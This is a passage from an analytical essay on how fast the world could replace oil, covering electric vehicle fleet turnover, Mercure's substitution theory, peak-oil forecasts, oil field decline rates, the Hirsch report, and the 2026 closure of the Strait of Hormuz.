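Newer cars are driven further, which has the opposite effect. Mercure, Lam and colleagues (2017), in *Integrated assessment modelling as a positive science*, compared British registrations with a survey that recorded number plates on the road. Cars less than ten years old appeared more often than their registrations would predict, and the newest appeared most often. Because electric cars would be newer than average during the transition, their share of driving would exceed their share of the fleet. If annual distance fell steadily by half over a car's life, a 30% share of the fleet after five years would mean about 37% of the distance. The difference is smaller later on, and in the fixed-life example electric cars would cover 90% of the distance after a little over 14 years, compared with 15 years to make up 90% of the fleet.

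Governments can also pay people to scrap their cars early. If owners replaced 9% of the fleet each year instead of 6%, the fixed-life example would take 10 years, but factories would have to build about 120 million cars a year instead of 80 million. Early scrapping can also affect drivers abroad. Germany's 2009 scrappage scheme sharply reduced its exports of used cars, and Held and colleagues cite research showing that new-car purchases did not make up for the lost supply, so some foreign buyers presumably kept an older car for longer.

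Cars have been lasting longer. Möring-Martínez, Senzeybek and colleagues modelled the European Union's car fleet to 2050 in *Quantifying the impact of fleet turnover on electric vehicle uptake in Europe* (2025). If cars survive at 2021 rates, battery cars make up 85% of the fleet in 2050. The share would be 92% if cars were scrapped as quickly as in 2008, and 78% if lifetimes keep lengthening. These differences are quite small over 25 years, which suggests that the date when sales shift to battery cars matters more than any likely change in scrappage.

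Electric cars also need to last, or factories will soon have to replace them too. *The closing longevity gap between battery electric vehicles and internal combustion vehicles* (2025) found that early battery cars in Great Britain were less reliable than cars with engines, but that newer ones last about as long. LSE's *Battery-powered electric vehicles now match petrol and diesel counterparts for longevity* (2025) puts the average life of battery cars at 18.4 years. Few are that old yet, so this figure is a statistical projection.

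The worked example's least realistic assumption is that every new car is electric from year zero. If electric cars' share of global sales instead rose steadily from 25% in 2025 to 100% in 2040, the fleet would not be 90% electric until about 2050.

### Mercure's theory of pairs

Lifetimes limit the pace only if buyers want the new technology and factories can supply it. *On the changeover timescales of technology transitions and induced efficiency changes* (Mercure, 2012) combines equipment lifetimes, demand and manufacturing capacity in one equation. Mercure wanted to calculate the speed of a transition from the properties of the technologies themselves, whereas Marchetti had measured it by fitting curves to past transitions.

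Suppose that technology 1 is replacing technology 2. Each year a proportion 1/τ₂ of the old units reach the end of their lives, where τ₂ is the old technology's lifetime. A proportion F₁₂ of the owners would prefer the new technology. Not all of them can get it, because an industry that is still small offers few units for sale. Mercure assumes that the chance of finding one depends on the new technology's share of all production capacity. Multiplying these quantities, and subtracting the owners who switch the other way, gives:

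dS₁/dt = S₁(1 − S₁)/T

1/T = t̄F₁₂/(t₁τ₂) − t̄F₂₁/(t₂τ₁)

S₁ is the new technology's share of the units in use. t₁ is how long its industry needs to multiply its production capacity by about 2.7, and t̄ is the average of that time across both industries. F₂₁ = 1 − F₁₂ is the proportion who prefer the old technology. The solution is a logistic curve with speed k = 1/T.

The time T therefore depends on both the lifetime of the old equipment and the growth of the industry replacing it, so the same technology can spread at different speeds in different markets. A good battery would spread faster among scooters than among ships, even if buyers liked it equally in both, because scooters wear out sooner.

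As written, the equation makes replacement too slow, because it removes a constant proportion of the old units each year, as in the 38-year case of random scrappage. To correct this, Mercure assumed that an old technology's market share could fall from 99% to 1% in one lifetime at the fastest, and multiplied the rate by 10 to match.

His main example is electricity generation, where the average power station lasts about 50 years and takes about 4 years to build. Mercure uses building time in place of t here, as a rough guide to how fast each industry can expand. With the factor of 10, the rate at which a new kind of station replaces an old one, if every investor prefers it, is:

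1/T = 10 × 4/(t₁τ₂) = 40/(t₁τ₂)

For a station that takes 4 years to build and replaces one that lasts 50, the rate is 40/(4 × 50), or 0.2 a year, so T is 5 years. Going from a 1% to a 99% share takes about 46 years, and the takeover time is 22 years.

Investors are rarely unanimous. If 60% prefer the new station and 40% the old, and the two have the same lifetime and building time, the net rate of replacement is a fifth of what it would be if everyone preferred the new one. The takeover time rises to 110 years, even though the equipment hasn't changed. *FTT:Power* (Mercure, 2012) therefore gives a range of takeover times from one lifetime to infinity, depending on investors' preferences. A past transition that took 80 years may have been slow because the old equipment lasted or because many buyers saw little reason to switch, and policy can do more about the second cause.

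The theory's factor of 10 is an assumption, chosen to give a sensible answer. In *An age structured demographic theory of technological change*, Mercure (2013) replaced the constant rate of loss with proper survival curves, but said that the theory still needed full testing against history. The theory excludes roads, power lines and other structures that people maintain indefinitely. For cars, Mercure suggested that the production times might largely cancel out, so that lifetimes would set the pace. If cars have a life of 16.7 years and every buyer prefers electric, the equation implies that electric cars would go from 1% to 99% of the fleet in about 15 years.

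### Cars

Sales in 2026 suggest that demand is limiting the spread of electric cars more than production is. IEA's *Quarterly sales of electric cars break records in several key markets* (2026) estimates that more than a million electric cars exported from China were still unsold in mid-2026. World electric car sales fell by 8% in the first quarter from a year earlier, after policy changes in China and the United States. They then rose by 35% between the first and second quarters, as the war in the Middle East drove up fuel prices. The IEA now expects electric cars to make up 29% of world car sales in 2026.

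China is furthest ahead among the large markets. Electric cars made up nearly 55% of its sales in 2025 and passed 60% in April 2026. In 2025, 70% of the battery cars on sale there cost less than the average conventional car. But the number of electric cars sold in China will probably not grow in 2026, because the whole car market is shrinking. When total sales fall, a rising electric share replaces the fleet more slowly than it would in a market of stable size.

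Electric cars made up 28% of new car sales in Europe in 2025, and the IEA expects about a third in 2026. In the United States, the share was just under 10% in 2025, and sales fell at the end of the year when tax credits ended. Nearly all new cars in Norway are electric, which is close to the assumption in the worked example. But the average car stays in Norway's fleet for almost 20 years, according to Held and colleagues, so many petrol cars bought in the late 2010s will still be running in the late 2030s.

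If worldwide electric car sales kept growing at 20% a year, as they did in 2025, and total car sales stayed near 80 million a year, every new car would be electric by 2033. If cars lasted 16.7 years on average and were scrapped in the same pattern as in Austria, about three-quarters of the fleet would be electric at the end of 2041, fifteen years from now. The IEA's scenarios are slower, with electric cars at around 50% of sales in 2035. If that share kept rising at the same pace afterward, electric cars would make up a little over 40% of the fleet at the end of 2041.

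Both projections hold the number of cars constant. If the fleet grows, some electric cars will add to it rather than replace petrol cars. However, sales of cars powered only by a combustion engine peaked in 2017 and do not return to that level in any of the IEA's scenarios.

### Two-wheelers and lorries

Scooters and motorcycles can change faster than cars because they wear out sooner. Mercure and colleagues calculated an average life of 7.3 years for motorcycles in Britain. Accidents destroy many of them early, so their scrappage is more random than that of cars. A fleet with that average life would be 90% electric after about 7 years if every motorcycle lasted the same time, and after 17 years if scrappage were entirely random.

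Electric two-wheelers are already popular. People in China and India, the two largest markets, bought 8.4 million of them in 2025, and sales doubled in Viet Nam. In the first three months of 2026, sales of electric two- and three-wheelers more than doubled in Southeast Asia and grew by over 30% in India. Each one saves little oil, though, because the scooter it replaces burns so little.

Lorries matter far more. Electric models made up 9% of world lorry sales in 2025. Their sales more than doubled from 2024, and nearly all of the growth was in China, where one new lorry in four was electric. The IEA reports that China's sales of electric heavy-freight lorries tripled to more than 200,000. Companies that make no diesel lorries, some of them from the machinery industry, took almost 30% of China's electric lorry market. This suggests that production can expand quickly when the product is simple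 enough for newcomers to build.

An electric lorry still costs two to three times as much to buy as a diesel one. In China the savings on fuel and maintenance can already make up the difference, and the IEA expects the same in Europe by 2030. Heavy lorries often work for ten to fifteen years, and longer where labour and repairs are cheap. Hauliers tend to run them hardest when they are new, so diesel use should start to fall before the number of diesel lorries does. Under current policies, the IEA expects electric lorries to be about 20% of world sales in 2035 but only about 10% of lorries in use.

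### Ships, aircraft, chemicals and heating

A merchant ship usually lasts 25 to 30 years. If every ship delivered from today ran without oil, a little over half the fleet would be oil-free in fifteen years. But shipyards still deliver ships that burn fuel oil. The main alternative for long voyages is liquefied natural gas, which is also a fossil fuel. Methanol and ammonia are at an earlier stage, and batteries suit ferries and other ships on short routes.

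Airliners last about as long as ships, and no manufacturer sells one that can cross an ocean without jet fuel. But airlines could change fuel without changing aircraft, because existing engines can burn synthetic kerosene or kerosene made from plants and waste fats, usually blended with conventional jet fuel. The pace would then depend on building the factories that make these alternatives, most of which don't exist yet. The alternatives still provide only a very small share of the world's jet fuel.

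Chemical plants have the same option in principle. The steam crackers that turn naphtha into ingredients for plastics can run for forty years or more, and many can process naphtha made from plants or old plastic. The difficulty is supplying the carbon and hydrogen. Chemical companies can also start from natural gas or coal, as some Chinese plants do, which reduces oil use but not fossil fuel use.

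Oil heating is easier to replace. An oil boiler lasts roughly 15 to 20 years, about as long as a car, and heat pumps are a proven replacement. The shift away from oil is less certain in cooking. Electric hobs can replace LPG where the electricity supply is reliable, but India's households are still moving to LPG from dirtier fuels.

### Which barrels can go in fifteen years

Petrol and diesel need separate estimates because electric cars mostly replace petrol, while lorries run on diesel. In 2013, road vehicles burned 34 EJ of petrol and 42 EJ of diesel, according to Mercure and colleagues. If the proportions are still similar, road transport's 47 mb/d consists of about 21 mb/d of petrol and 26 mb/d of diesel. The other quantities in the table are Enerdata's shares applied to a total of 100 mb/d.

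| Use | Oil, mb/d | Typical equipment life | Most that could go by the end of 2041 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol vehicles | 21 | cars about 17 years, motorcycles about 7 | three-quarters |
| Diesel road vehicles | 26 | 10–15 years, often longer | half |
| Homes, services and farming | 11 | boilers 15–20 years | half |
| Industry | 7 | often 20 years or more | half |
| Aircraft, ships and trains | 14 | 25–30 years | little |
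| Chemicals, bitumen and other materials | 21 | 40 years or more for a cracker | little |

The figure for petrol comes from the faster of the two projections for cars. The estimates of one half are rough judgements, which assume that sales of electric lorries, heat pumps and electric furnaces will soon rise quickly, as sales of electric cars have. On these assumptions, the world could replace about 38 mb/d of oil in fifteen years without scrapping equipment early. If it stays closer to the IEA's current course, replacing a little over 40% of petrol and perhaps a fifth of road diesel, the total would be nearer 14 mb/d.

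The premise that replacing oil takes decades is therefore too broad. Fifteen to twenty years is enough to replace oil in cars, scooters and boilers once nearly all buyers choose the substitute, and most of the uncertainty is about when they will. But most of the 35 mb/d used by aircraft, ships, trains and chemical plants will still be needed in 2041 unless companies build fuel and feedstock plants on a scale they have not yet attempted.

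## Falling oil production and emergency replacement programmes

Whether replacing 14 or even 38 mb/d of oil in fifteen years would be enough depends on how fast oil supply falls in that time. The argument's first premise is that supply will fall, because of geology or an event such as the war that cut off Gulf oil in 2026. Individual oil fields do decline, but world supply is the sum of thousands of fields of different ages. People have been predicting its peak since the nineteenth century, usually for ten or twenty years ahead.

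### Hubbert's curve

The best-known method of forecasting a peak came from M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell. In 1956 Hubbert forecast that American oil production would peak around 1970, and it did. He reasoned that a region's production starts at zero, must eventually return to zero, and can't add up to more than the oil that companies are able to recover. The usual mathematical version applies the logistic curve to the total amount of oil produced so far:

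P = kQ(1 − Q/U)

P is production per year, Q is the oil produced so far, U is the total that companies will ever recover, and k sets how fast production rises and falls. Production peaks at kU/4 a year, when companies have produced half of the recoverable oil (Q = U/2), and the decline then mirrors the rise.

The formula requires a value for U. For the United States, Hubbert calculated that production would peak in about 1965 if U was 150 billion barrels and in about 1970 if it was 200 billion. Estimates of U for the world varied even more. *Trends in Oil Supply and Demand* (Zucchetto, 2006), a summary of a US National Research Council workshop on peak oil, gives US Geological Survey estimates ranging from 2,248 to 3,896 billion barrels.

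The forecast date of peak production also depends on how steeply production is assumed to fall afterwards. *Peaking of World Oil Production* (Hirsch, Bezdek and Wendling, 2005) discusses two forecasts that the US Energy Information Administration made in 2000. Both assumed 3,003 billion barrels of recoverable oil, and production that grew by 2% a year until the peak. One assumed that production would then fall by 2% a year, which put the peak in 2016. The other assumed a much steeper fall, which put the peak in 2037 because companies would have pumped more of the oil beforehand. Hirsch and colleagues thought 2016 more credible, because American production had fallen about as gradually as it had risen.

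### The forecasts of the 2000s

Hirsch and colleagues collected twelve forecasts of the peak in world oil production. Five put it no later than about 2010. Shell expected it in 2025 or later, and the energy economist Michael Lynch saw no peak. The forecasts were mostly about conventional oil, which flows freely through porous rock to a well.

The evidence for an early peak was better than its present reputation suggests. *Peaking Oil Production*, an article for policymakers by the same three authors in Issues in Science and Technology, pointed out that companies had been finding less oil per exploratory well for over a decade, despite much better seismic surveys. It also answered economists who expected high prices to bring out more oil. Production in the United States outside Alaska and Hawaii had kept falling even though prices had tripled in 1973–74 and doubled again in 1979–80, and drilling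 technology had improved greatly.

American production then recovered as companies combined horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing, in which they pump fluid into dense rock at high pressure to crack it and release the oil. This oil is called tight oil or shale oil. (Oil shale is a different material, a rock that yields oil only when heated.) The IEA's *The Implications of Oil and Gas Field Decline Rates* (September 2025) puts American oil production at 20 mb/d in 2024, almost three times its level fifteen years earlier. World output of tight oil doubled from about 5 mb/d in 2015 to 10 mb/d in 2024, and over 90% of it was American. The price operators needed to earn a reasonable return fell from above $90 a barrel before 2014 to about $50 by 2024.

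Hirsch and colleagues also devoted a chapter to North American natural gas, presenting its apparent decline as a warning against trusting optimists about oil. But unconventional gas now makes up 30% of world gas production, and nearly all of it is American shale gas.

The pessimists were closer to right about conventional crude. Its output was about 64 mb/d in both 2000 and 2024, while its share of world oil production fell from 85% of about 76 mb/d to just under 65% of 98 mb/d. However, output stayed level instead of falling, and some producers in OPEC, the oil exporters' group, were deliberately limiting production. Almost all the growth in total production came from tight oil, Canadian oil sands and the light liquids produced with natural gas.

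### Running short of oil and running short of buyers

World oil production could peak because geology limits supply or because demand peaks first. In the first case, buyers want more oil than companies can produce, and the price rises until some buyers go without. In the second, companies could produce more oil than buyers want, so the price tends to fall and some oil stays in the ground. Annual production might look the same in both cases, but only the first would cause the shortage on which the argument depends.

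The IEA's scenario for limiting global warming to 1.5°C shows a peak of the second kind, with demand falling to about 55 mb/d in 2035. With continued investment, existing and already approved conventional projects could supply 64 mb/d that year, so companies would not need to approve new projects that take many years to develop. Evans (2025), in *IEA reiterates 'no new oil and gas needed'*, stresses that this conclusion holds only if demand falls that quickly. Demand would have to fall by some 45 mb/d in ten years, more than the 38 mb/d it could fall in fifteen years without scrapping equipment early.

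A shortage could also come from a mistaken forecast of demand. A new conventional project takes almost 20 years on average from exploration licence to first production. If companies stop looking for oil because they wrongly expect demand to fall, they can't correct the mistake quickly. Tight oil is an exception, because an operator can start production as little as three months after approval.

### How fast oil fields decline

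A field's decline rate is the percentage by which its output falls each year. Output falls because pressure drops as oil is extracted and the wells produce more water. Operators slow the decline by drilling extra wells or injecting water and gas, so the rate depends on how much they spend.

The IEA distinguishes two rates of decline in a field's output. The *observed* rate is the average annual fall since the field's peak, including the effect of the operator's investment. The *natural* rate is how fast output would fall if the operator kept the field running but made no further capital investment. Few fields have declined this way, so the IEA estimates the natural rate from observed rates and spending.

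The IEA calculates an average observed decline rate of 5.6% a year for conventional oil, using records from about 15,000 oil and gas fields. Production falls by 2.7% a year at the largest fields and by 11.6% at small ones. It falls by 9.7% a year in Europe, where most fields are offshore, and by 1.8% in the Middle East.

The 5.6% applies to fields past their peak, so it is not a forecast for world supply, which also includes new fields and fields still increasing their output. The IEA estimates that if all investment stopped at the end of 2025, world production would fall by about 8%, or 5.5 mb/d, a year over the following decade. The table shows how much of that loss continued investment would prevent.

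| Source of oil production in 2035 | mb/d |
|---|---|
| Existing fields with no further investment | 42 |
| Investment in conventional fields past their peak | +10 |
| Fields that have not yet peaked | +5 |
| Conventional projects already approved | +7 |
| Investment in tight oil, oil sands and other unconventional oil | +18 |
| **Total without newly approved conventional projects** | **82** |

A fall from 98 mb/d to 82 mb/d by 2035 is 1.8% a year. Without the investment in unconventional oil, production would fall to 64 mb/d, or about 4% a year. To keep production level until 2050, companies would need another 47 mb/d from new conventional projects. Oil already discovered could supply about 28 mb/d of this. To supply the rest, they would have to find around 10 billion barrels a year, slightly more than they have found recently.

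Oil and gas companies have invested about $550 billion a year since 2019, nearly 90% of it to offset declining production. More than three-quarters of the tight-oil wells that started up in the United States in 2025 were needed to make up for falling output from older wells. The IEA estimates that investing $540 billion a year would keep oil and gas production near current levels until 2050, which is less than the roughly $570 billion invested in 2025.

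The evidence therefore supports the first premise only in a conditional form, that supply will fall quickly if companies stop investing. Geology makes lost output expensive to replace, but it does not by itself force a decline in the next few decades.

### The Hirsch report

*Peaking of World Oil Production*, usually called the Hirsch report, is the best-known attempt to compare falling production with emergency replacement. The US Department of Energy's National Energy Technology Laboratory paid for it. Hirsch and colleagues treated the peak as a risk with an unknown date and asked how much warning the world would need.

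The study's estimates assume a crash programme, in which governments and companies approve everything immediately and build as fast as physically possible. Resilience's summary of the study, *The Mitigation of the Peaking of World Oil Production* (2005), calls this the best case because real decisions would take longer.

The authors saw no affordable way for governments to speed up the replacement of vehicles, so most of the relief had to come from new supplies of fuel that existing engines could burn. Each technology had to be commercial or nearly so, and capable of supplying or saving millions of barrels a day. A fuel process also had to turn more than half of the energy it used into finished fuel. Five options passed:

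| Option | Years before any effect | Effect ten years after that, mb/d | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| More efficient vehicles | 3 | 3 | fuel economy of new cars rises by 30%, and later by 50% |
| Liquid fuel from natural gas | 3 | 2 | factories near remote gas fields |
| Heavy oil and oil sands | 3 | 8 | 5.5 from Venezuela and 2.5 from Canada |
| Liquid fuel from coal | 4 | 5 | five plants a year, each making 100,000 barrels a day |
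| Enhanced oil recovery | 5 | 3 | carbon dioxide pushes more oil out of old fields |

The model for the coal plants was Sasol Three in South Africa, which took just over three years to build after the Iranian revolution. This was a favourable case because the plant was a near copy of one on the same site and the builders were already experienced.

Hirsch and colleagues drew each option as a wedge, with no effect during the delay and steady growth afterwards. Together the wedges come to about 14 mb/d after 10 years and 24 mb/d after 15, close to the "roughly 25" that Resilience gives. (The report's own text is more generous about the tenth year, at 15–20 mb/d.)

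They then compared the wedges with a scenario in which production peaks at 100 mb/d and falls by 2% a year. They based this rate on American production, which had fallen by about 1.7% a year after 1970. They also assumed that demand would keep growing by 2% a year. The shortfalls below come from combining these assumptions and extending each wedge in a straight line.

| Start of crash programme | Shortfall 10 years after the peak | Shortfall 15 years after the peak |
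|---|---|---|
| At the peak | 27 mb/d | 37 mb/d |
| 10 years before | 6 mb/d | 16 mb/d |
| 20 years before | none | none |

These results match the report's conclusions. Starting a replacement programme at the peak leaves a large shortage for more than two decades, starting ten years earlier delays and reduces the shortage, and starting twenty years earlier may avoid it.

Most of the gap in this calculation comes from growth in demand. If the programme starts at the peak, the gap to fill after 15 years is 61 mb/d. Falling production accounts for 26 mb/d of that, and the other 35 mb/d is extra oil that buyers would have wanted if supply had never run short.

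### Decline against replacement

A simpler comparison keeps demand at 100 mb/d and asks whether the crash programme can replace what the fields lose. If production declines at a rate d, the loss after 15 years is:

100 × (1 − (1 − d)^15)

The last column of the table gives the head start that the programme would need to prevent any shortage during those 15 years.

| Decline rate | Comparable situation today | Lost after 15 years | Still missing after 25 mb/d of relief | Head start needed |
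|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | no new conventional projects, but other investment continues | 26 mb/d | 1 mb/d | 3–4 years |
| 5% | investment in unconventional oil stops too, and conventional fields do somewhat worse | 54 mb/d | 29 mb/d | about 14 years |
| 8% | all investment stops | 71 mb/d | 46 mb/d | about 22 years |

At 2%, the programme almost catches up within 15 years even if nobody prepares. The shortage peaks at around 6.5 mb/d in the fourth and fifth years, while most of the new plants are still under construction. At 8%, the programme replaces barely a third of the loss.

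The 8% case is unlikely to last, because a shortage would raise the price of oil, giving companies a strong reason to invest again. The longer head starts also rely on wedges that keep growing for decades, which Hirsch and colleagues considered less and less realistic.

### Objections to the estimate

Hirsch and colleagues acknowledged that their calculation ignored the effect of prices on demand. Even without a shortage, demand grew much more slowly than they assumed. The official forecast they used was for world consumption of 121 mb/d in 2025, about 17 mb/d more than the actual figure.

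They answered those who expected high prices to solve the problem by saying that "demand destruction" is a polite name for lost jobs. Hirsch's later article in Power Magazine, *The mother of all energy crises*, suggests that each 1% fall in world oil supply would reduce world economic output by about 1%. That may be reasonable for a sudden shortage, but it is too pessimistic over a decade. American oil use fell by 13% between 1973 and 1983, yet the economy grew by more than a fifth despite severe recessions.

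The report also left out electric cars. Carmakers had tried and failed to sell them in the 1990s, and the report treated a revival as too unpredictable to include. This omission hardly matters for a programme starting in 2005, since electric vehicles were saving only 1.7 mb/d twenty years later, but it would matter far more for a programme starting now.

A more basic objection is that nearly all the relief came from other fossil fuels. More efficient vehicles provided only about a tenth of it, according to the study's estimates. Making liquid fuel from coal or oil sands releases more carbon dioxide than producing conventional oil, and the cars, lorries and filling stations would stay the same. The 25 mb/d is therefore an estimate of how fast the world could replace conventional oil wells, which is a smaller task than replacing oil.

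Some of the wedges now look too large even for that task. Canada did add about 2.5 mb/d from its oil sands, but over twenty years of ordinary investment. Hirsch and colleagues, setting Venezuela's politics aside, expected the country to add 5.5 mb/d of extra-heavy oil, but its output of that oil was 0.5 mb/d in 2024, the same as in 2003. Liquid fuels from coal and gas together supplied less than 1 mb/d in 2024. Nobody ran a crash programme, so these figures don't refute the estimate, but they show how much it relied on a few places. On the other hand, American production grew by about 12 mb/d in fifteen years, mostly from a source Hirsch and colleagues hadn't counted. That is roughly half the relief they expected from a worldwide emergency effort.

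The peak that the paper warned of didn't arrive. It had listed this possibility among its "wildcards", along with new gas discoveries and scientific breakthroughs. It argued that preparing too early would waste a modest amount of money, while preparing too late would be disastrous. But a crash programme is costly insurance. If governments had started one in 2005 and it had gone to plan, it would have added some 25 mb/d of mostly expensive fuel by 2020, in a market that shale was already supplying. Similarly, American companies abandoned their large oil-shale projects when oil prices fell in the 1980s.

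### How much warning the world needs

With level demand and a 2% decline in production, the same wedges need a head start of less than four years. Preparation must start twenty years ahead only if demand keeps growing during a shortage or production declines much faster than 2%.

The argument about delay still holds. Factories and fuel plants take years to build, and extra money cannot get any output from them until they are finished. A crash programme that begins when supply starts to fall will therefore be late, and the faster the fall, the larger the early shortage. Cheaper preparations can shorten the delay without committing to the full programme. For example, a government could approve sites and pay for a first plant of each kind, so that builders had a working design to copy, as they did at Sasol Three.

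### A programme with today's technologies

Hirsch repeated the exercise a few years later for the journal *Energy Policy*. In *Power Magazine*, he reported that a worldwide crash programme might provide 25–35 mb/d after 20 years, from more efficient vehicles and from substitutes made with coal, gas, oil sands and shale. He concluded that even a 2% decline would leave the world tens of millions of barrels a day short. The new version still relied on liquid fuels, so it doesn't show how much oil electric vehicles and heat pumps could replace.

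The estimates based on equipment lifetimes, 38 mb/d for a fast switch and 14 mb/d on the current course, give a rough answer. The table compares them with the same three decline rates, again assuming that demand would otherwise stay at 100 mb/d.

| Decline rate | Balance after 15 years, fast switch | Balance after 15 years, current course |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12 mb/d to spare | 12 mb/d short |
| 5% | 16 mb/d short | 40 mb/d short |
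| 8% | 33 mb/d short | 57 mb/d short |

The fast switch replaces about 50% more oil than the Hirsch programme. It could also start sooner, because factories already make more than 20 million electric cars a year. Its savings would build up slowly, so some shortage would still be likely in the first few years. Governments could cover the shortage by adding some of Hirsch's substitute fuels, but this would increase emissions.

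Electric vehicles can't help where the substitute for oil must be another liquid fuel, as in aviation. A factory for synthetic jet fuel is a large chemical plant, much like the coal plants in the Hirsch report, and the first would take about four years to open. If companies could then open five a year, each making 100,000 barrels a day, replacing the 7 mb/d that aircraft use would take another 14 years. For aviation, then, it is still sensible to start preparing nearly two decades ahead.

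## The 2026 oil shock as a test of rapid replacement

In 2026 the world lost about 12% of its oil supply in two months, which left much less time to react than a decline of 2% or even 8% a year would. American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran on 28 February began a war that closed the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow sea passage out of the Persian Gulf. About a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas (LNG) normally passes through the strait, according to *Iran war could slash global oil demand by over 4% by 2035*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. This shock is the closest the world has come to a test of whether it can replace oil quickly and whether losing oil slows computing.

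### Two closures in five months

With few tankers able to leave, Gulf producers shut down wells. By April they were pumping 14.4 mb/d less than before the war, and world supply had fallen from about 108 mb/d to 95.1 mb/d, according to the May edition of the IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026). North Sea Dated, the price of crude cargoes due to load within weeks, reached $144 a barrel. In mid-April it was a record $35 above the price of futures contracts for later delivery, because buyers urgently needed oil but expected the shortage to ease.

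In mid-June the United States and Iran agreed on a framework for ending the war, and oil prices fell by about 5% in a day (Okasaka, Lerh and colleagues, 2026, *Shippers remain cautious on Hormuz strait transit*). The Strait of Hormuz reopened later that week, after nearly four months. Oil and LNG were moving again, and Brent, the main international benchmark for crude, was heading back towards $80 a barrel (World Oil, 2026, *Hormuz reopens, but obstacles remain as oil markets seek path to normalcy*).

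The truce soon broke down. Gulf exports, including those from ports outside the strait, peaked at 20 mb/d at the start of July, then fell to about 12 mb/d as new fighting effectively closed the strait again. Crude touched $105 on 23 July, according to the IEA's August *Oil Market Report* (2026). Xinhua's *IEA cuts 2026 global oil demand forecast* (2026) reported that Gulf producers were still holding back more than 10 mb/d in August.

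Exports recovered in the autumn even though attacks on ships continued. Some tankers now cross the strait at night with their location systems off, then transfer their oil to other tankers waiting in the Gulf of Oman. Ship & Bunker's *Investors Break Oil Gains Pattern As Glut Signs Persist* (2026) put November's oil flows from the Gulf at more than 80% of their pre-war level. Brent was about $93 on 3 December, and prices were roughly 30% higher than before the war.

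By November the Gulf had lost 2.8 billion barrels of oil supply and 60 billion cubic metres of gas, according to IEA figures in the Reuters story. That much oil would supply the world for 27 days. The oil loss averages 10 to 11 mb/d over the nearly nine months since the war began.

### Stocks

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent some of their oil to ports outside the strait. Producers elsewhere could add little at short notice. Between the start of the year and May, the IEA raised its forecast of 2026 output growth in the Americas by just over 0.6 mb/d. Stock withdrawals and lower consumption had to cover most of the remaining gap.

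Comparing forecasts from before the war with recent ones shows roughly how much of the lost supply lower consumption and storage each covered. In February the IEA expected supply to grow by 2.4 mb/d in 2026 and demand by 0.85 mb/d, according to *Global oil demand to rise 850 kb/d in 2026* (Shafaq News, 2026). By November it expected supply to fall by 4.8 mb/d and demand by 2.7 mb/d, according to *国际能源署预计第四季度全球石油供应转向过剩* (崔, Xinhua, 2026). Average supply for the year is therefore about 7.2 mb/d lower than the IEA expected in February, and demand is about 3.6 mb/d lower. Lower consumption covers about half of the lost supply, and storage covers the rest.

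Most of the storage half was good luck. The world had been heading for a surplus of around 3 mb/d in 2026, which would have gone into storage. The war used up that surplus, so stocks fall by a net amount of less than 1 mb/d over the year. A shortage caused by declining oil fields would probably not start from such a large surplus.

Withdrawals were much faster while the strait was closed. Stocks that the IEA can observe, including oil on ships, fell by about 250 million barrels in March and April. By the end of August they were down by 507 million. They rose in October for the first time since June, but were still 462 million barrels lower than before the war.

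The world had about 8.3 billion barrels in observed stocks when the war started. If stocks alone had covered April's loss of 12.8 mb/d, they would have lasted 21 months. In practice, they would have stopped covering the loss well before that, because pipelines and refineries need a minimum amount of oil to operate and because crude can't be used in place of diesel. Diesel is still scarce even though crude is becoming plentiful again. *Oil drops as Hormuz traffic rebounds* (Rao, 2026) reports that G7 countries were releasing stockpiles in October to bring diesel prices down. Stocks can cover a shortfall for months, but the estimates for replacing even 14 mb/d of oil run to fifteen years.

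### Using less

World oil demand in May was 5.8 mb/d lower than a year earlier, a fall of 5–6%. The IEA thinks this was probably the low point, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA revises down 2026 oil demand forecast* (2026). Demand was down by 5 mb/d in the second quarter as a whole and by 3.8 mb/d in the third. The IEA expects it to be down by 2.7 mb/d in the fourth, according to Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026).

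These figures measure fuel deliveries, so a fall in "demand" includes fuel that people wanted but couldn't buy. In its June report, the IEA blamed both high prices and disrupted supplies of refined products for the second-quarter fall. The first large cuts came in petrochemicals and aviation. Chemical plants couldn't get enough raw material, and the price of jet fuel nearly tripled after Middle Eastern exports stopped. Refiners processed about 5 mb/d less crude in April than a year earlier, and China's seaborne crude imports fell by 3.6 mb/d between February and April. By June the cuts had spread to every type of oil product and almost every region, according to Argus Media's *IEA cuts 2026 demand forecast, sees huge 2027 surplus* (2026).

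Airlines and chemical plants were among the first to cut back, although their uses of oil are the hardest to replace. Airlines have no other fuel available in quantity, but they can cancel flights. Being able to do without a product for a few months is therefore a poor guide to how easily it can be replaced.

### Switching to something else

Buyers responded to high fuel prices by choosing electric vehicles. The IEA expects electric cars to make up 29% of car sales in 2026. That is about 23 million cars, at most 3 million more than in 2025.

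Their effect on oil use this year is tiny. Electric vehicles avoided 1.7 mb/d of oil use in 2025. Divided among some 85 million electric cars, that is roughly 0.02 mb/d per million cars, which overstates the saving per car because the total also includes electric lorries, buses and scooters. Three million extra cars would therefore save about 0.06 mb/d over a full year, or 1% of the fall in oil demand in May. All 23 million would save under half a million barrels a day. The vehicle fleet turns over too slowly for electric cars to save much more within months.

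Electric vehicles bought before the war helped far more. They displaced 1.7 mb/d of oil, nearly as much as the world took from stocks on average between March and October, and they will keep displacing oil every year. The IEA names electrification and better fuel economy among the reasons road-fuel demand is recovering slowly. This supports the Hirsch report's main conclusion that replacement helps in a shortage only if it begins well beforehand.

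Power stations switched fuels faster, but they mostly replaced gas. The war temporarily removed nearly 20% of world LNG supply, and several Asian and European countries burned more coal instead, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*. Renewable generation is on course to grow by more than 8% in 2026 and overtake coal as the largest source of electricity. This growth reduces the need for imported gas, but power stations burn little oil, so renewables can't replace much oil until more vehicles and boilers run on electricity.

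### Computing during the shock

The crisis could have slowed computing by making electricity scarce, interrupting the supply of chip materials, or raising construction and transport costs.

The evidence is best for electricity. Gas prices in Asia and Europe reached their highest level since the energy crisis of 2022–23, and some regions took emergency measures to save energy. But according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, power systems mostly coped, helped by extra LNG from North America. The IEA expects world electricity demand to grow faster in 2026 than in 2025, and growth in China to rise from 5.2% to 5.5%. Changemakr Asia's summary of the same work lists data centres among the main causes of growth through 2027. The United States has more data-centre capacity than any other country, and it produces enough gas to export a surplus.

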